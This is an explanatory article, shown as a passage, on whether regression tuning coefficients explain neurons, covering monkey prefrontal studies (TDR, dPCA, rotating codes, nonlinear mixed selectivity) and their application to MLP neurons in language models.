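# Can Regression-Based Tuning Coefficients Explain Neurons in Language Models?

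## Tuning, population activity and the units of a language model

A tuning coefficient is the weight of one variable in a regression that predicts the activity of one neuron. Neuroscientists use these weights to describe neurons in animals performing a task. For example, one neuron fires faster when dots on a screen drift right, and another when the animal is about to look left. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, run the same kind of regression on the artificial neurons of language models, with variables such as a text's language or a noun's grammatical number.

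*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016, before today's models, examined recurrent networks neuron by neuron and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) defend borrowing methods from neuroscience because both fields study how distributed neural mechanisms produce complex behaviour. They also note that neuroscientists learned early that the activity profiles of individual neurons are often not enough to show how a system computes. An accurate tuning coefficient can therefore leave a neuron's function unexplained.

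### One neuron and one regression

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaques to watch a field of moving coloured dots and report either the direction of motion or the prevailing colour by moving their eyes to one of two targets. A cue told the monkey which to judge. During each run of the task, called a trial, electrodes in prefrontal cortex recorded spikes, the brief voltage pulses that neurons emit. Smoothing the spikes over a short time window gives a firing rate, in spikes per second.

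For one neuron and two task variables, the basic regression is

r = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + error

Here r is the firing rate on a trial, x₁ might be the strength of the motion (from −1 for fully leftward to 1 for fully rightward) and x₂ the animal's choice (0 for the left target, 1 for the right). Least-squares fitting finds the values of b₀, b₁ and b₂ that minimize the sum of the squared errors over all trials. The coefficient b₁ is the predicted difference in firing rate for a one-unit difference in motion when the choice stays the same. If b₀ = 12, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 5, the model predicts 20 spikes per second for fully rightward motion and a rightward choice, and 14 for fully leftward motion and the same choice.

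Activity changes during a trial, so experimenters usually fit the equation separately at each moment and obtain a curve b₁(t) instead of a single number. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) reports that some neurons in frontal cortex encode the stimulus early in the trial, others keep encoding it through a delay, and others begin to encode it late.

The meaning of b₁ also depends on the other terms in the equation. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* fits each neuron's firing rate to the benefit on offer (0, 1, 2, 4 or 8), the choice (0 for reject, 1 for accept) and the expected reward, which is benefit multiplied by choice. Expected reward is always zero on rejected offers, so the coefficient for benefit is the slope of firing rate against benefit on those offers only. On accepted offers, the slope is the sum of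 the coefficients for benefit and expected reward.

A neuron whose activity depends on several task variables has mixed selectivity. The mixing is linear if the variables' effects add up, and nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a test for tasks in which an animal must remember one cue and compare it with a second. The test measures how much the neuron's activity changes when the second cue changes, once for each remembered cue. The mixing is linear if these changes are equal and nonlinear if they differ. In the extreme case, a neuron responds to one combination of features but to none of them alone, which *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* illustrates with the "grandmother" cell.

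The additive equation misdescribes such a neuron. Suppose a cell fires 8 spikes per second when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and is silent in the other three cases, and all four cases are equally common. The best additive fit is b₀ = −2, b₁ = 4, b₂ = 4. Both coefficients are sizeable, although neither variable affects the cell on its own, and when both variables are 0 the equation predicts an impossible rate of −2. Adding a product term b₃x₁x₂ fixes this, but the experimenter has to think of including it.

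### Many neurons as one point

A condition is one combination of task variables, such as strong rightward motion and weak red in trials where motion is relevant. Averaging a neuron's firing rate over all trials of a condition removes much of the noise. It also lets experimenters match neurons condition by condition, even if they never recorded them together. For example, Mante and colleagues pooled 388 single neurons with 1,014 signals that may each combine several nearby cells, and they recorded most of these units in separate sessions.

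For each condition at each moment, each neuron's average activity is one coordinate of a point in N-dimensional space, where N is the number of neurons. The point traces a path as the trial goes on. A direction in this space, or population axis, assigns a weight to each neuron, and projecting the activity onto it means taking the weighted sum.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points spread out most. It subtracts each neuron's overall mean, computes the covariance of every pair of neurons, and finds the eigenvectors of the resulting N-by-N matrix. Each eigenvector is an axis at right angles to the others, and its eigenvalue is the variance along it. If two neurons each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The axis that weights both neurons equally then accounts for 90% of the variance, and the axis for the difference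 between them accounts for the rest.

PCA uses no information about the task. Bayones and colleagues point out that its leading components can mostly reflect the passage of time within the trial. Each of them can also blend several variables. Another way to choose an axis is to use regression and weight each neuron by its coefficient for one variable. This is the idea behind targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR).

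### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a residual stream, a running total at each token position. Each layer adds to the total twice, once from its attention block and once from its MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called the feedforward block). The attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions, while the MLP block works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total into a score for every token that might come next.

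Inside the MLP block, neuron number u computes

nᵤ = g(x · inᵤ)

where x is the residual-stream vector after the attention block has added to it, inᵤ is the neuron's list of input weights, and g is a nonlinear function such as one that sets negative values to zero. (Many recent models multiply in a second term.) The block then adds nᵤ · outᵤ to the residual stream, where outᵤ is the neuron's list of output weights. An MLP neuron therefore has a side that determines when it is active and a side that determines what its activity adds, and the two sets of weights are separate.

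To apply the regression to a language model, a researcher replaces the firing rate with nᵤ and the trial with a token or a sentence. The variable x₁ might be 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones. In a brain, the error term includes noise that varies from trial to trial, whereas a model with fixed weights gives essentially the same activation whenever it processes the same text. The model's error term is therefore the part of the neuron's behaviour that the chosen variables do not explain.

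A probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the variable from the activations. For instance, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack (2023)* trains linear classifiers on the MLP neurons of a layer to tell whether a token has some property. A probe's weights are decoding weights, which depend on how the neurons vary together and can differ from the coefficients from regressing each neuron's activation on the variable.

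### Privileged and arbitrary coordinates

A tuning coefficient belongs to one coordinate of an activation vector, and some coordinates can be replaced with many others without changing the network's outputs. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, imagine a linear network that represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). With different weights, "noun" could become (0.5, −3, 2), "singular" could become (1.5, 7, 4) and "animal" could become (6, −2.5, 1), and the network would still produce the same outputs. The first coordinate would then have a coefficient of 0.5 for noun, 1.5 for singular and 6 for animal. A regression would recover these values exactly, but they reflect only the choice of coordinates.

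Ferrando and colleagues explain that in a linear network that multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂, one can rotate the intermediate vector and build the reverse rotation into W₂ without changing the output. This fails if a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately in between, because the order of operations then matters. For example, setting negative values to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives roughly (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged. The architecture therefore singles out one coordinate system, called a privileged basis, and there is some reason to expect a feature to line up with a single neuron.

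MLP neurons sit just after such a nonlinearity, unlike residual-stream coordinates. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported a possible effect of this difference in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce the model's preference for verbs that agree with their subject. Sets of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than sets of coordinates from the MLP block's output, which has as many dimensions as the residual stream and no nonlinearity of its own. They hypothesize that the neurons' privileged basis explains the gap.

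A theoretical analysis, *Contravariance Theory (2026)*, finds privileged axes in the attention and MLP branches of a transformer but none in the residual stream. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested in 12 models whether the residual stream's coordinate system is wholly arbitrary. They matched each coordinate of one model to the best-correlated coordinate of another, checked the match on held-out sentences, and repeated the procedure after rotating the coordinates at random. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 with the rotated ones, a small gap that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation that the researchers optimised for the match did far better than either.

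The gap was close to zero in untrained networks and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that part of it may come from Adam, an optimisation algorithm that scales each weight's update separately. Residual-stream coordinates are therefore not quite arbitrary, but a tuning coefficient on one of them deserves only slightly more trust than a coefficient on a random direction.

A privileged neuron need not have a single meaning either. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a unit in an image classifier that was highly active for both lipstick and wild boars. They attribute polysemanticity to the free change of coordinates, but concede that nonlinearities do not eliminate it. Polysemanticity in MLP neurons must therefore have some further cause, and the usual candidate is superposition, the storage of more features than there are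 dimensions. The nearest biological counterpart is mixed selectivity, but neuroscientists define that by the variables they chose to test, while a polysemantic neuron may respond to features that nobody has named.

### Four meanings of "explaining a neuron"

Suppose an MLP neuron has a large coefficient for plural nouns. Someone who says the coefficient explains the neuron could be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

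The most modest claim is that the coefficient predicts the neuron's activity on new inputs. The usual measure for a regression is R², the share of the variance in activity that the prediction accounts for. Researchers can test written descriptions in the same way. A person or another model reads the description and guesses the activity for each text, and the researcher correlates the guesses with the real values. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat predicting activity as the goal of most existing explanations, and insist that the test inputs differ from the ones used to produce the description.

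Naming the variable that the neuron carries is harder, because many variables are correlated. A neuron that seems to track plurals may be tracking a final *s*. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat naming as a search through a list of candidate concepts for the one that best matches the neuron's activity. They prove that with enough randomly drawn inputs, the chosen concept is nearly as good a match as the best one on the list. For common measures of similarity, the possible shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of inputs. The proof does not ensure a correct name if the right concept is missing from the list, or if the model is later given inputs of a different kind. As a caution, they describe a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly detects lung opacity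 but actually responds to hospital-specific markings.

The choice of score also affects which label seems to fit a neuron best. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine testing a neuron that is active for pets on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, "animal" does as well as "pet". If it is the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron, "dog" does as well as "pet". Dividing the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Only five of the 18 scores they examined, including Pearson correlation, reliably penalised labels that were too narrow or too broad.

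A third claim concerns the neuron's effect on the output. Correlation with the input cannot establish this effect, so researchers intervene on the model's activations. In an ablation, they replace the neuron's activity with zero or its average and see what changes in the output. In steering, they set the activity to a chosen value or add a direction to the model's activations. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions (2025)* used steering to check descriptions that automated pipelines had written from activating inputs, and found that the descriptions failed to capture the features' effects on the output. *ADAG (2026)*, a system that describes neurons automatically, accordingly generates two descriptions, one of the text that activates a neuron and one of the continuations that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

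Solinsky and Pakhomov studied grammatical number in Pythia-70m, a small language model, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. More of these directions were active on plural nouns than had any effect on the verb when the researchers altered them, so activity on plural nouns does not guarantee an effect on the verb. Neuroscientists have the same worry about population axes. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* warns that axes found by correlation with task variables may be unrelated to what drives behaviour.

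The strongest claim is that an explanation accounts for everything the neuron does, on all inputs, including rare ones, and for every output it influences. Replacing the neuron with such an explanation would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Yan and colleagues call an explanation faithful if its concept closely matches the neuron's activity, which is a correlation. In a stricter sense, a faithful explanation matches the neuron's part in the computation. Arora and colleagues come closer to this stricter sense with two measurements on a set of neurons. They first set everything outside the set to its average and measure how much of the model's preference for the right verb survives, ideally all of it. They then do the same to the set itself, and ideally none of the preference survives. Even perfect results on both would cover only one behaviour, and would not show what the same neurons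 do in a page of computer code.

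## How regression coefficients became population axes in monkey experiments

Mante and colleagues used an experiment with coloured moving dots to study how prefrontal cortex uses one signal while ignoring another that arrives at the same time. They could not answer this clearly from single neurons, whose responses mixed several task variables. They therefore used targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR) to combine the tuning coefficients of all recorded units into a few population axes. Another group later analysed the same recordings with a different method, so it is possible to see how much of the original result depended on TDR.

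### One stimulus and two questions

The cue on each trial was the shape and colour of the fixation point, where the monkey held its gaze. A red and a green target appeared, followed by the dots, which stayed on for 0.75 seconds. After a delay of 0.3 to 1.5 seconds, the fixation point disappeared and the monkey looked at one of the targets. In the motion context, it earned a reward for choosing the target on the side most dots moved towards. In the colour context, the correct target was the one that matched the colour of most dots, regardless of which side it was on.

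Motion and colour each took six values, from strong evidence for one target to strong evidence for the other, and varied at random from trial to trial. The same dots could therefore require opposite eye movements under different cues. Monkey A completed 163,187 trials and monkey F completed 123,550. Both monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant signal and only weakly on the irrelevant one.

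This design also helps the regression separate the effects of motion and choice. On correct trials in the motion context, the direction of motion always agrees with the choice, so it would be hard to distinguish their effects using those trials alone. The two can disagree on error trials and in the colour context, and Mante and colleagues fitted their coefficients to all of these trials together.

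A common explanation for such flexible behaviour was early selection, in which the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches prefrontal cortex. If so, the motion signal in prefrontal cortex should largely disappear when the monkey judges colour.

### From coefficients to axes

TDR begins with a separate regression for each neuron i at each time t:

rᵢ(t) = b₀ᵢ(t) + b₁ᵢ(t)·choice + b₂ᵢ(t)·motion + b₃ᵢ(t)·colour + b₄ᵢ(t)·context + error

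These are ordinary tuning coefficients. To get a direction in the population, one takes a single variable, such as motion, and lists its coefficients for all N neurons at one moment:

b₂(t) = (b₂₁(t), b₂₂(t), …, b₂N(t))

This vector is the predicted effect of motion on the activity of the whole population.

Individual coefficients are noisy, so Mante and colleagues denoised the coefficient vectors. They ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the condition averages, kept the first 12 components, and projected each vector onto the subspace that these components span. This discards the part of each vector outside that subspace, which could include a weak but real signal. To check reliability, they split the trials into two halves and estimated the axes from each. After denoising, the weights from the two halves agreed closely, and on average the population's paths in one half explained 94%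 of the variance in the other.

Each variable still has a different vector at each moment. For each variable, TDR keeps only the longest vector, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The vectors of different variables may overlap, so the last step before projection is to orthogonalise them. The procedure leaves the choice vector as it is and subtracts the part of the motion vector that points along it. It then treats colour and context the same way. Suppose two neurons have choice coefficients of 4 and 3, and motion coefficients of 2 and 4. Scaling the choice vector to length 1 gives the choice axis (0.8, 0.6). The motion vector extends 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4 units along this axis. Subtracting 4 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (−1.2, 1.6), and scaling that to length 1 gives the motion axis (−0.6, 0.8).

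The neuron with a motion coefficient of +2 now has a negative weight on the motion axis. After orthogonalisation, a neuron's weight on an axis is no longer its tuning coefficient and can have the opposite sign.

The last step is to project the condition averages onto the axes. In the example, a one-unit change in choice moves the activity by (4, 3), which projects to 5 on the choice axis and 0 on the motion axis. A one-unit change in motion moves the activity by (2, 4), which projects to 2 on the motion axis and 4 on the choice axis. After orthogonalisation, the projection onto the choice axis therefore still depends on motion, although the projection onto the motion axis no longer depends on choice.

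Orthogonalization also guarantees right angles between the final axes, so those angles are not evidence that the variables are separable. Bayones and colleagues give the same warning about PCA, which forces its components to be orthogonal. Evidence of separability has to come from the coefficients before orthogonalization. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* follows this rule with a modified version of TDR, applied to 410 units from two monkeys. Two variables pass its separability test if their coefficient vectors are less correlated than two noisy measurements of the same vector would be. The vectors for benefit, choice and expected reward passed. The test is weak because overlapping vectors can pass it, but the measured correlations were also modest at most.

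### What the axes showed in prefrontal cortex

Mante and colleagues plotted the coefficients of all units against each other and found no clusters. Some units responded to only one of the four variables, but they lay on a continuum with units that had almost every combination of coefficients, so any boundary between "motion neurons" and "choice neurons" would have been arbitrary. Yet in monkey A the four variables produced clearly different patterns across the population, so weighted sums of the units' responses could separate the variables even though single units responded to mixtures of them.

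The projections formed curved paths. After the dots appeared, the population's activity moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two choices. It also moved along the motion and colour axes, in a direction that depended on which target the evidence favoured, and it moved further when the evidence was stronger. After the dots disappeared, the activity kept its position on the choice axis, but its displacement along the other two axes was almost gone. Mante and colleagues concluded that the choice axis represents the evidence accumulated so far, while the motion and colour axes represent the evidence at each moment.

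Irrelevant signals persisted, contrary to what early selection predicts. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore pushed the activity further along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength did. Yet the irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, while the relevant motion had a large effect. Signals were somewhat weaker when irrelevant, but this reduction seemed much too small to explain the behaviour.

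The researchers also considered whether the brain might select a signal by changing the angle between that signal's axis and the choice axis. If so, motion would push activity towards a choice in one context and at right angles to the choice axis in the other. But when they estimated the axes separately for each context, the axes spanned largely the same subspaces. The motion and choice axes kept their directions, as did the colour axis in monkey A.

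The motion results held in both monkeys, but the colour results held in only one. In monkey F, the coefficients for colour and choice were strongly correlated across units, so the two variables were not separable in the population. Orthogonalisation removed most of the colour vector, and the remaining axis explained little of the variance. Early selection predicts a colour signal that resembles a choice. However, a weak colour signal also appeared along the remaining axis in both contexts, and Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early selection in this case.

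### What a trained network added

The recordings gave evidence against several mechanisms but didn't suggest one that worked. To find a candidate, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, in which units feed back onto each other, on a version of the task. The network received noisy motion and colour inputs, along with a context signal indicating which was relevant, and had to output +1 or −1 based on the relevant input. Training specified the correct answers but not how the network should compute them.

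The trained network's activity followed similar curved paths but differed markedly in one way: the swings along the motion and colour axes did not fade while the input was on. Mante and colleagues took this to mean that the sensory input to a monkey's prefrontal cortex weakens once the animal has decided.

Researchers know all of a network's connections, so they can work out why its activity changes as it does. With the sensory inputs switched off, the network had many states in which its activity barely changed. In each context, these states lay roughly along a line, called a line attractor, that ran parallel to the choice axis. Changes along the line lasted while changes in any other direction died away, so the network could accumulate evidence by moving along the line.

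The lasting effect of an input depends on a second direction, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. Close to a point on the line, the dynamics are approximately linear:

dx/dt = Mx

Here x is the displacement from that point and M is a matrix that depends on the connections and the context. One eigenvalue of M is close to zero. Its right eigenvector ρ gives the direction of the line, and its left eigenvector s is the selection vector. With s and ρ scaled so that s · ρ = 1, a brief input i eventually leaves the activity displaced by (s · i)ρ.

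A made-up example with three coordinates shows how this can select an input. Let the line run along (1, 0, 0), and let a pulse of motion be (1, 1, 0) and a pulse of colour (1, 0, 1). Both pulses initially move the activity one unit along the line. In the motion context, let s be (1, 1, −1). Once the activity has settled, the motion pulse has moved it 2 units along the line and the colour pulse 0. In the colour context, let s be (1, −1, 1), which reverses the results. The inputs and the line are the same in both contexts, and only the way the activity settles after a pulse differs.

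In the trained network, motion pulses had about the same immediate projection onto the line in both contexts, but they produced a large lasting movement only when motion was relevant. The overlap between an input and the choice direction therefore did not predict how much the input would influence the choice.

Mante and colleagues also checked TDR against the network's known connections. The choice vector from the regression lay close to the line attractor. The motion vector matched the true input weights well when they estimated it from colour trials, but it pointed largely along the choice axis when they estimated it from motion trials, because relevant motion accumulates there. The same regression can thus recover an input in one context and the accumulated result of that input in another. TDR does not estimate the selection vector, which determines whether an input affects the choice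 in this network.

### Demixed PCA

TDR gives one axis per variable, but it doesn't require those axes to capture much of the activity. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, measured how much activity TDR left out in a different task. Monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. The data came from 832 prefrontal neurons in 12 conditions, one for each combination of six first-vibration frequencies and two decisions.

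Two TDR components, one for the stimulus and one for the decision, captured 22% of the variance in the firing rates. Averaging the neurons with significant tuning, a more traditional summary, captured 23%. The first six principal components captured 69%.

The comparison is uneven because it sets six components against two. Much of what PCA captured was also change over time within the trial, and TDR isn't meant to describe changes common to all conditions. When Mante and colleagues counted only differences between conditions in the dots experiment, the four task axes explained more variance than the principal components at many time points. A more serious problem for TDR is that Kobak and colleagues still found decision-related activity in its stimulus component and stimulus-related activity in its decision component.

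Their alternative, demixed PCA (dPCA), tries to keep most of the activity while separating the variables. Let X be the data matrix, with one row per neuron and each neuron's mean subtracted. Ordinary PCA chooses a matrix D that minimises

L = ‖X − DᵀDX‖²

The matrix D compresses the activity of N neurons into a few components, and Dᵀ expands these back to N neurons. The loss is the total squared reconstruction error.

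For dPCA, one first splits the data into parts by averaging:

X = X_time + X_stimulus + X_decision + X_interaction + X_noise

X_time is the average course of a trial over all conditions. X_stimulus holds the differences between stimuli, including how they change over time, and X_decision does the same for decisions. X_interaction contains effects of the stimulus that depend on the decision. The method then minimises

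L = Σ ‖X_p − F_p D_p X‖²

where the sum runs over every part p except the noise. D_p compresses the activity and F_p expands it again, and unlike in PCA these can be unrelated matrices. For the stimulus part, the full activity X goes in, with time and decision still mixed into it, and only the stimulus averages should come out. The best D_stimulus therefore has to suppress everything else. The rows of D_p are decoding weights, not tuning coefficients. Each term of the sum has an exact solution through reduced-rank regression, a form of regression that limits the number of dimensions.

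dPCA can assign several components to one variable, so it can reveal structure that a single axis would miss. Bayones and colleagues describe its application to premotor cortex activity in monkeys that compared the temporal patterns of two vibrations. Information about the first pattern occupied two nearly orthogonal subspaces, one persistent and one transitory. A TDR axis fixed at a single moment would have shown one of these or a blend of both. Unlike PCA, dPCA does not force the axes of different components to be at right angles, so the near-orthogonality is also informative.

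Because dPCA is more flexible, it can fit noise, as other decoding methods can. Kobak and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large weights and set its strength by testing on held-out data. Their neurons also came from many recording sessions, so they had to assemble artificial trials from neurons that had not been recorded together.

### Stimulus information that rotates

Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, returned to the recordings from the dots task, with 762 units from monkey A and 640 from monkey F. Their method, model-based TDR, describes the activity in one condition as

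Y = x₁W₁S₁ + x₂W₂S₂ + … + noise

Y is a table of firing rates with one row for each of the N neurons and one column for each of the T time points, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the values of the task variables. Each variable has its own W, with N rows and r columns, and its own S, with r rows and T columns. Their product WS is a table of ordinary tuning coefficients, one for every neuron at every time point. If there were no limit on r, fitting this model would be equivalent to fitting all of TDR's separate regressions.

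The restriction to a small r is what ties the neurons together, because every neuron's coefficient curve must then be a mixture of r shared curves:

bᵢ(t) = wᵢ₁s₁(t) + … + wᵢᵣsᵣ(t)

If r = 1, the coefficients of all neurons follow the same time course and differ only in size and sign. The variable then has one fixed axis, as TDR assumes. If r = 2, some neurons can encode the variable early and others late, and the direction that represents it can change during the trial.

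Aoi and colleagues chose r from the data by adding dimensions one at a time according to the Akaike information criterion, which weighs goodness of fit against the number of parameters. They also included the absolute strength of motion and colour as variables, because some neurons responded more to evidence in one direction than in the other. Every variable needed at least two dimensions, and at least three in monkey A.

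This changed the account of the stimulus signals. Early in the trial, the activity for motion or colour moved out along a single direction that was well correlated with the original TDR axis. It then began to turn into other dimensions, so its projection onto the TDR axis faded even though information about the stimulus persisted throughout the recorded period. For example, a signal of constant length 1 has a projection of 0.5 on its original axis after turning 60 degrees, and zero after turning 90 degrees.

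Measuring with one axis therefore caused at least a large part of the fading that Mante and colleagues had attributed to weaker sensory input. To test whether the rotation was real, Aoi and colleagues compared it with the rotation in artificial data that had the same means and covariances across neurons, times and conditions but no further structure. The rotation exceeded chance for motion, colour, choice and context, although less consistently for colour in monkey F.

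Mante and colleagues had checked whether the code changed over time by estimating new axes for motion, colour and context at each moment. These axes explained about as much variance as the fixed ones, with a similar time course. This check should have exposed a rotation, but it may have failed because coefficients from a single moment are noisy, whereas the later model pools all moments when it estimates the shared curves. Aoi and colleagues also tested their projections on trials they had not used for fitting and found stronger encoding than with the single axes at nearly all times, which makes their result the more convincing of the two.

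For each variable, Aoi and colleagues also worked out how much of a unit's response belonged to the early, middle and late directions. The units again showed a continuous spread instead of falling into groups by timing, and the early and later phases came from one broadly tuned population.

The purpose of the rotation is unclear. Aoi and colleagues could decode motion accurately about 150 milliseconds after the dots appeared, and colour after about 200. By 300 to 350 milliseconds, roughly when the choice signal began to rotate, they could predict the choice with better than 95% accuracy. They suggest that the rotation might mark a commitment to a decision or the start of planning the eye movement, but the data are consistent with either. The estimated number of dimensions is also uncertain, because it probably depends on the number of neurons and trials. Monkey F had fewer of both, and its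 estimates were lower.

### Whether the brain reads the axis

Recordings analysed in these ways can show that a population carries information about a variable, when it does so, and whether a weighted sum can separate that variable from others, but not whether any other neurons compute that sum. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* suggests that other neurons could compute it just by having connection strengths that match the axis. Fixed connections would be enough because the axes in that experiment were mostly stable while their variables mattered to the animal. However, the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal neurons, not from the neurons that receive their signals.

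In the dots task, Aoi and colleagues could predict the choice from the early direction alone almost as well as from the whole choice subspace. The middle and late directions also carried choice information, but it seemed redundant, and the researchers could not say what purpose it served. They state that successful decoding does not imply a causal role.

Even a model that fits neural activity well may not show which mechanism produced it. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted models to the prefrontal activity of monkeys that had to integrate different inputs in different contexts. Two explanations performed equally well. In one, the recurrent dynamics change with the context and briefly amplify the inputs. In the other, the inputs change slightly with the context. The second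 explanation reopens the possibility that some of the selection happens before prefrontal cortex, though more subtly than complete filtering.

*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* makes a related argument. If an input changes by Δ between two contexts, the change affects the decision only through Δ · s, where s is again a selection vector, averaged over the contexts. A small change along s can therefore matter more than a large change at right angles to it, which has no effect on the decision. This makes the size of a signal on a regression axis a poor guide to its influence. The paper cites several studies for and several against the early filtering of irrelevant evidence, and treats the question as open.

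More direct evidence would come from changing the activity along an axis and observing the effect on behaviour. In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025) did this in artificial networks. Their monkeys chose between two options that were rewarded 70% and 30% of the time, and these probabilities switched at an unannounced point. The researchers recorded 573 to 1,023 prefrontal neurons at once in each session and used TDR to find an axis for the probability that the switch had happened. Activity along this axis generally rose after an unrewarded choice, fell after a rewarded one, and peaked around the trial when the monkey changed its preference.

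Kim and colleagues also trained networks to imitate this behaviour and found a similar axis in them. Adding a brief input along that axis biased the networks' choices, so the axis had a causal effect in the networks. The researchers did not perturb the monkeys' neurons, so in the monkeys they could only examine whether trial-to-trial fluctuations along the reversal axis correlated with fluctuations along the choice axis. Such a correlation could also arise if both followed a third signal.

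## Mixed selectivity in cortical recordings

The regressions behind TDR are additive, so they miss nonlinear mixed selectivity, which is common in prefrontal neurons. One group of neuroscientists argues that this selectivity lets an animal switch flexibly between tasks. More recent recordings suggest that it can also appear early in learning and fade as the animal masters a task. These views imply different expectations of how much a tuning coefficient can tell us about a cell.

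### Four conditions and a readout neuron

Suppose two task variables, x₁ and x₂, are each +1 or −1, which makes four conditions. Three neurons respond with r₁ = x₁, r₂ = x₂ and r₃ = (x₁ + x₂)/2, where a negative value means firing below the neuron's average rate. The first two neurons have pure selectivity and the third has linear mixed selectivity. The table shows where the four conditions lie in the space of the three activities, both for these neurons and when the third responds to the product x₁x₂ instead.

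| x₁ | x₂ | Third cell responds to (x₁ + x₂)/2 | Third cell responds to x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) |

With the first set of cells, the third coordinate is always the average of the other two, so all four points lie in a plane. More cells of the same kind would tilt or stretch the plane, but the points would still lie in a plane.

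Suppose a downstream neuron takes a weighted sum of these activities and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. It should fire when x₁ and x₂ have equal signs and stay silent otherwise, which is a version of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. Whatever its weights, its input from additive cells has the form ax₁ + bx₂. To fire in both equal-sign conditions, it needs a + b > θ and −a − b > θ, and adding these gives θ < 0. To stay silent in the other two, it needs a − b < θ and −a + b < θ, which gives θ > 0, so no choice of weights can satisfy all four inequalities.

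The product cell solves the problem by making the four points the corners of a tetrahedron. The downstream neuron can then use that cell alone, with a threshold of zero. Every other split of the conditions is also possible, because b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁x₂ can take any four values at the four points. For example, (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/4 equals 1 when both variables are +1 and 0 otherwise. Additive cells allow 14 of the 16 ways to assign "fire" or "stay silent" to four conditions, all but XOR and its reverse. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mixed selectivity* that the splits that need high dimensionality become the majority as the number of conditions grows.

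An additive regression on the product cell gives a coefficient of zero for both x₁ and x₂. The cell is therefore untuned by the usual criterion, even though it is the cell that makes the task solvable. Miller and Fusi (2013) describe a less extreme cell, recorded in a task in which an animal learns which pictures go together. It distinguishes between two possible second pictures only if picture A came first. If x₁ = +1 stands for A, the cell's activity could be (x₂ + x₁x₂)/2. The coefficient for x₂ is then 0.5, although the actual slope is 1 after picture A and 0 after the other picture.

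### The memory task

The best-known evidence that prefrontal cortex contains such a code comes from an analysis that Mattia Rigotti led in 2013. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) base much of their argument in *Why neurons mix* on it. Two monkeys were shown two objects in succession and had to remember the objects and their order. The two objects were always different and came from a set of four, which gave 12 possible sequences. In recognition blocks, the monkey then watched a second sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In recall blocks, the monkey saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The 12 sequences and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

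Rigotti's team analysed 237 neurons from lateral prefrontal cortex, and a large proportion had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One of them responded to object C when it appeared first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly to A and D when they appeared second, but only in recall blocks and only after C.

To see how much information these combinations carried, the team removed the cells' ordinary tuning. For task type, they added noise that equalized each cell's average response across recognition and recall blocks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. A decoder could still recover task type from the population. Its accuracy was at chance early in the trial and approached its level with the original responses as the monkey had more objects to remember. A decoder could also still recover the identities of the first and second objects after the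 team removed the cells' ordinary tuning to them.

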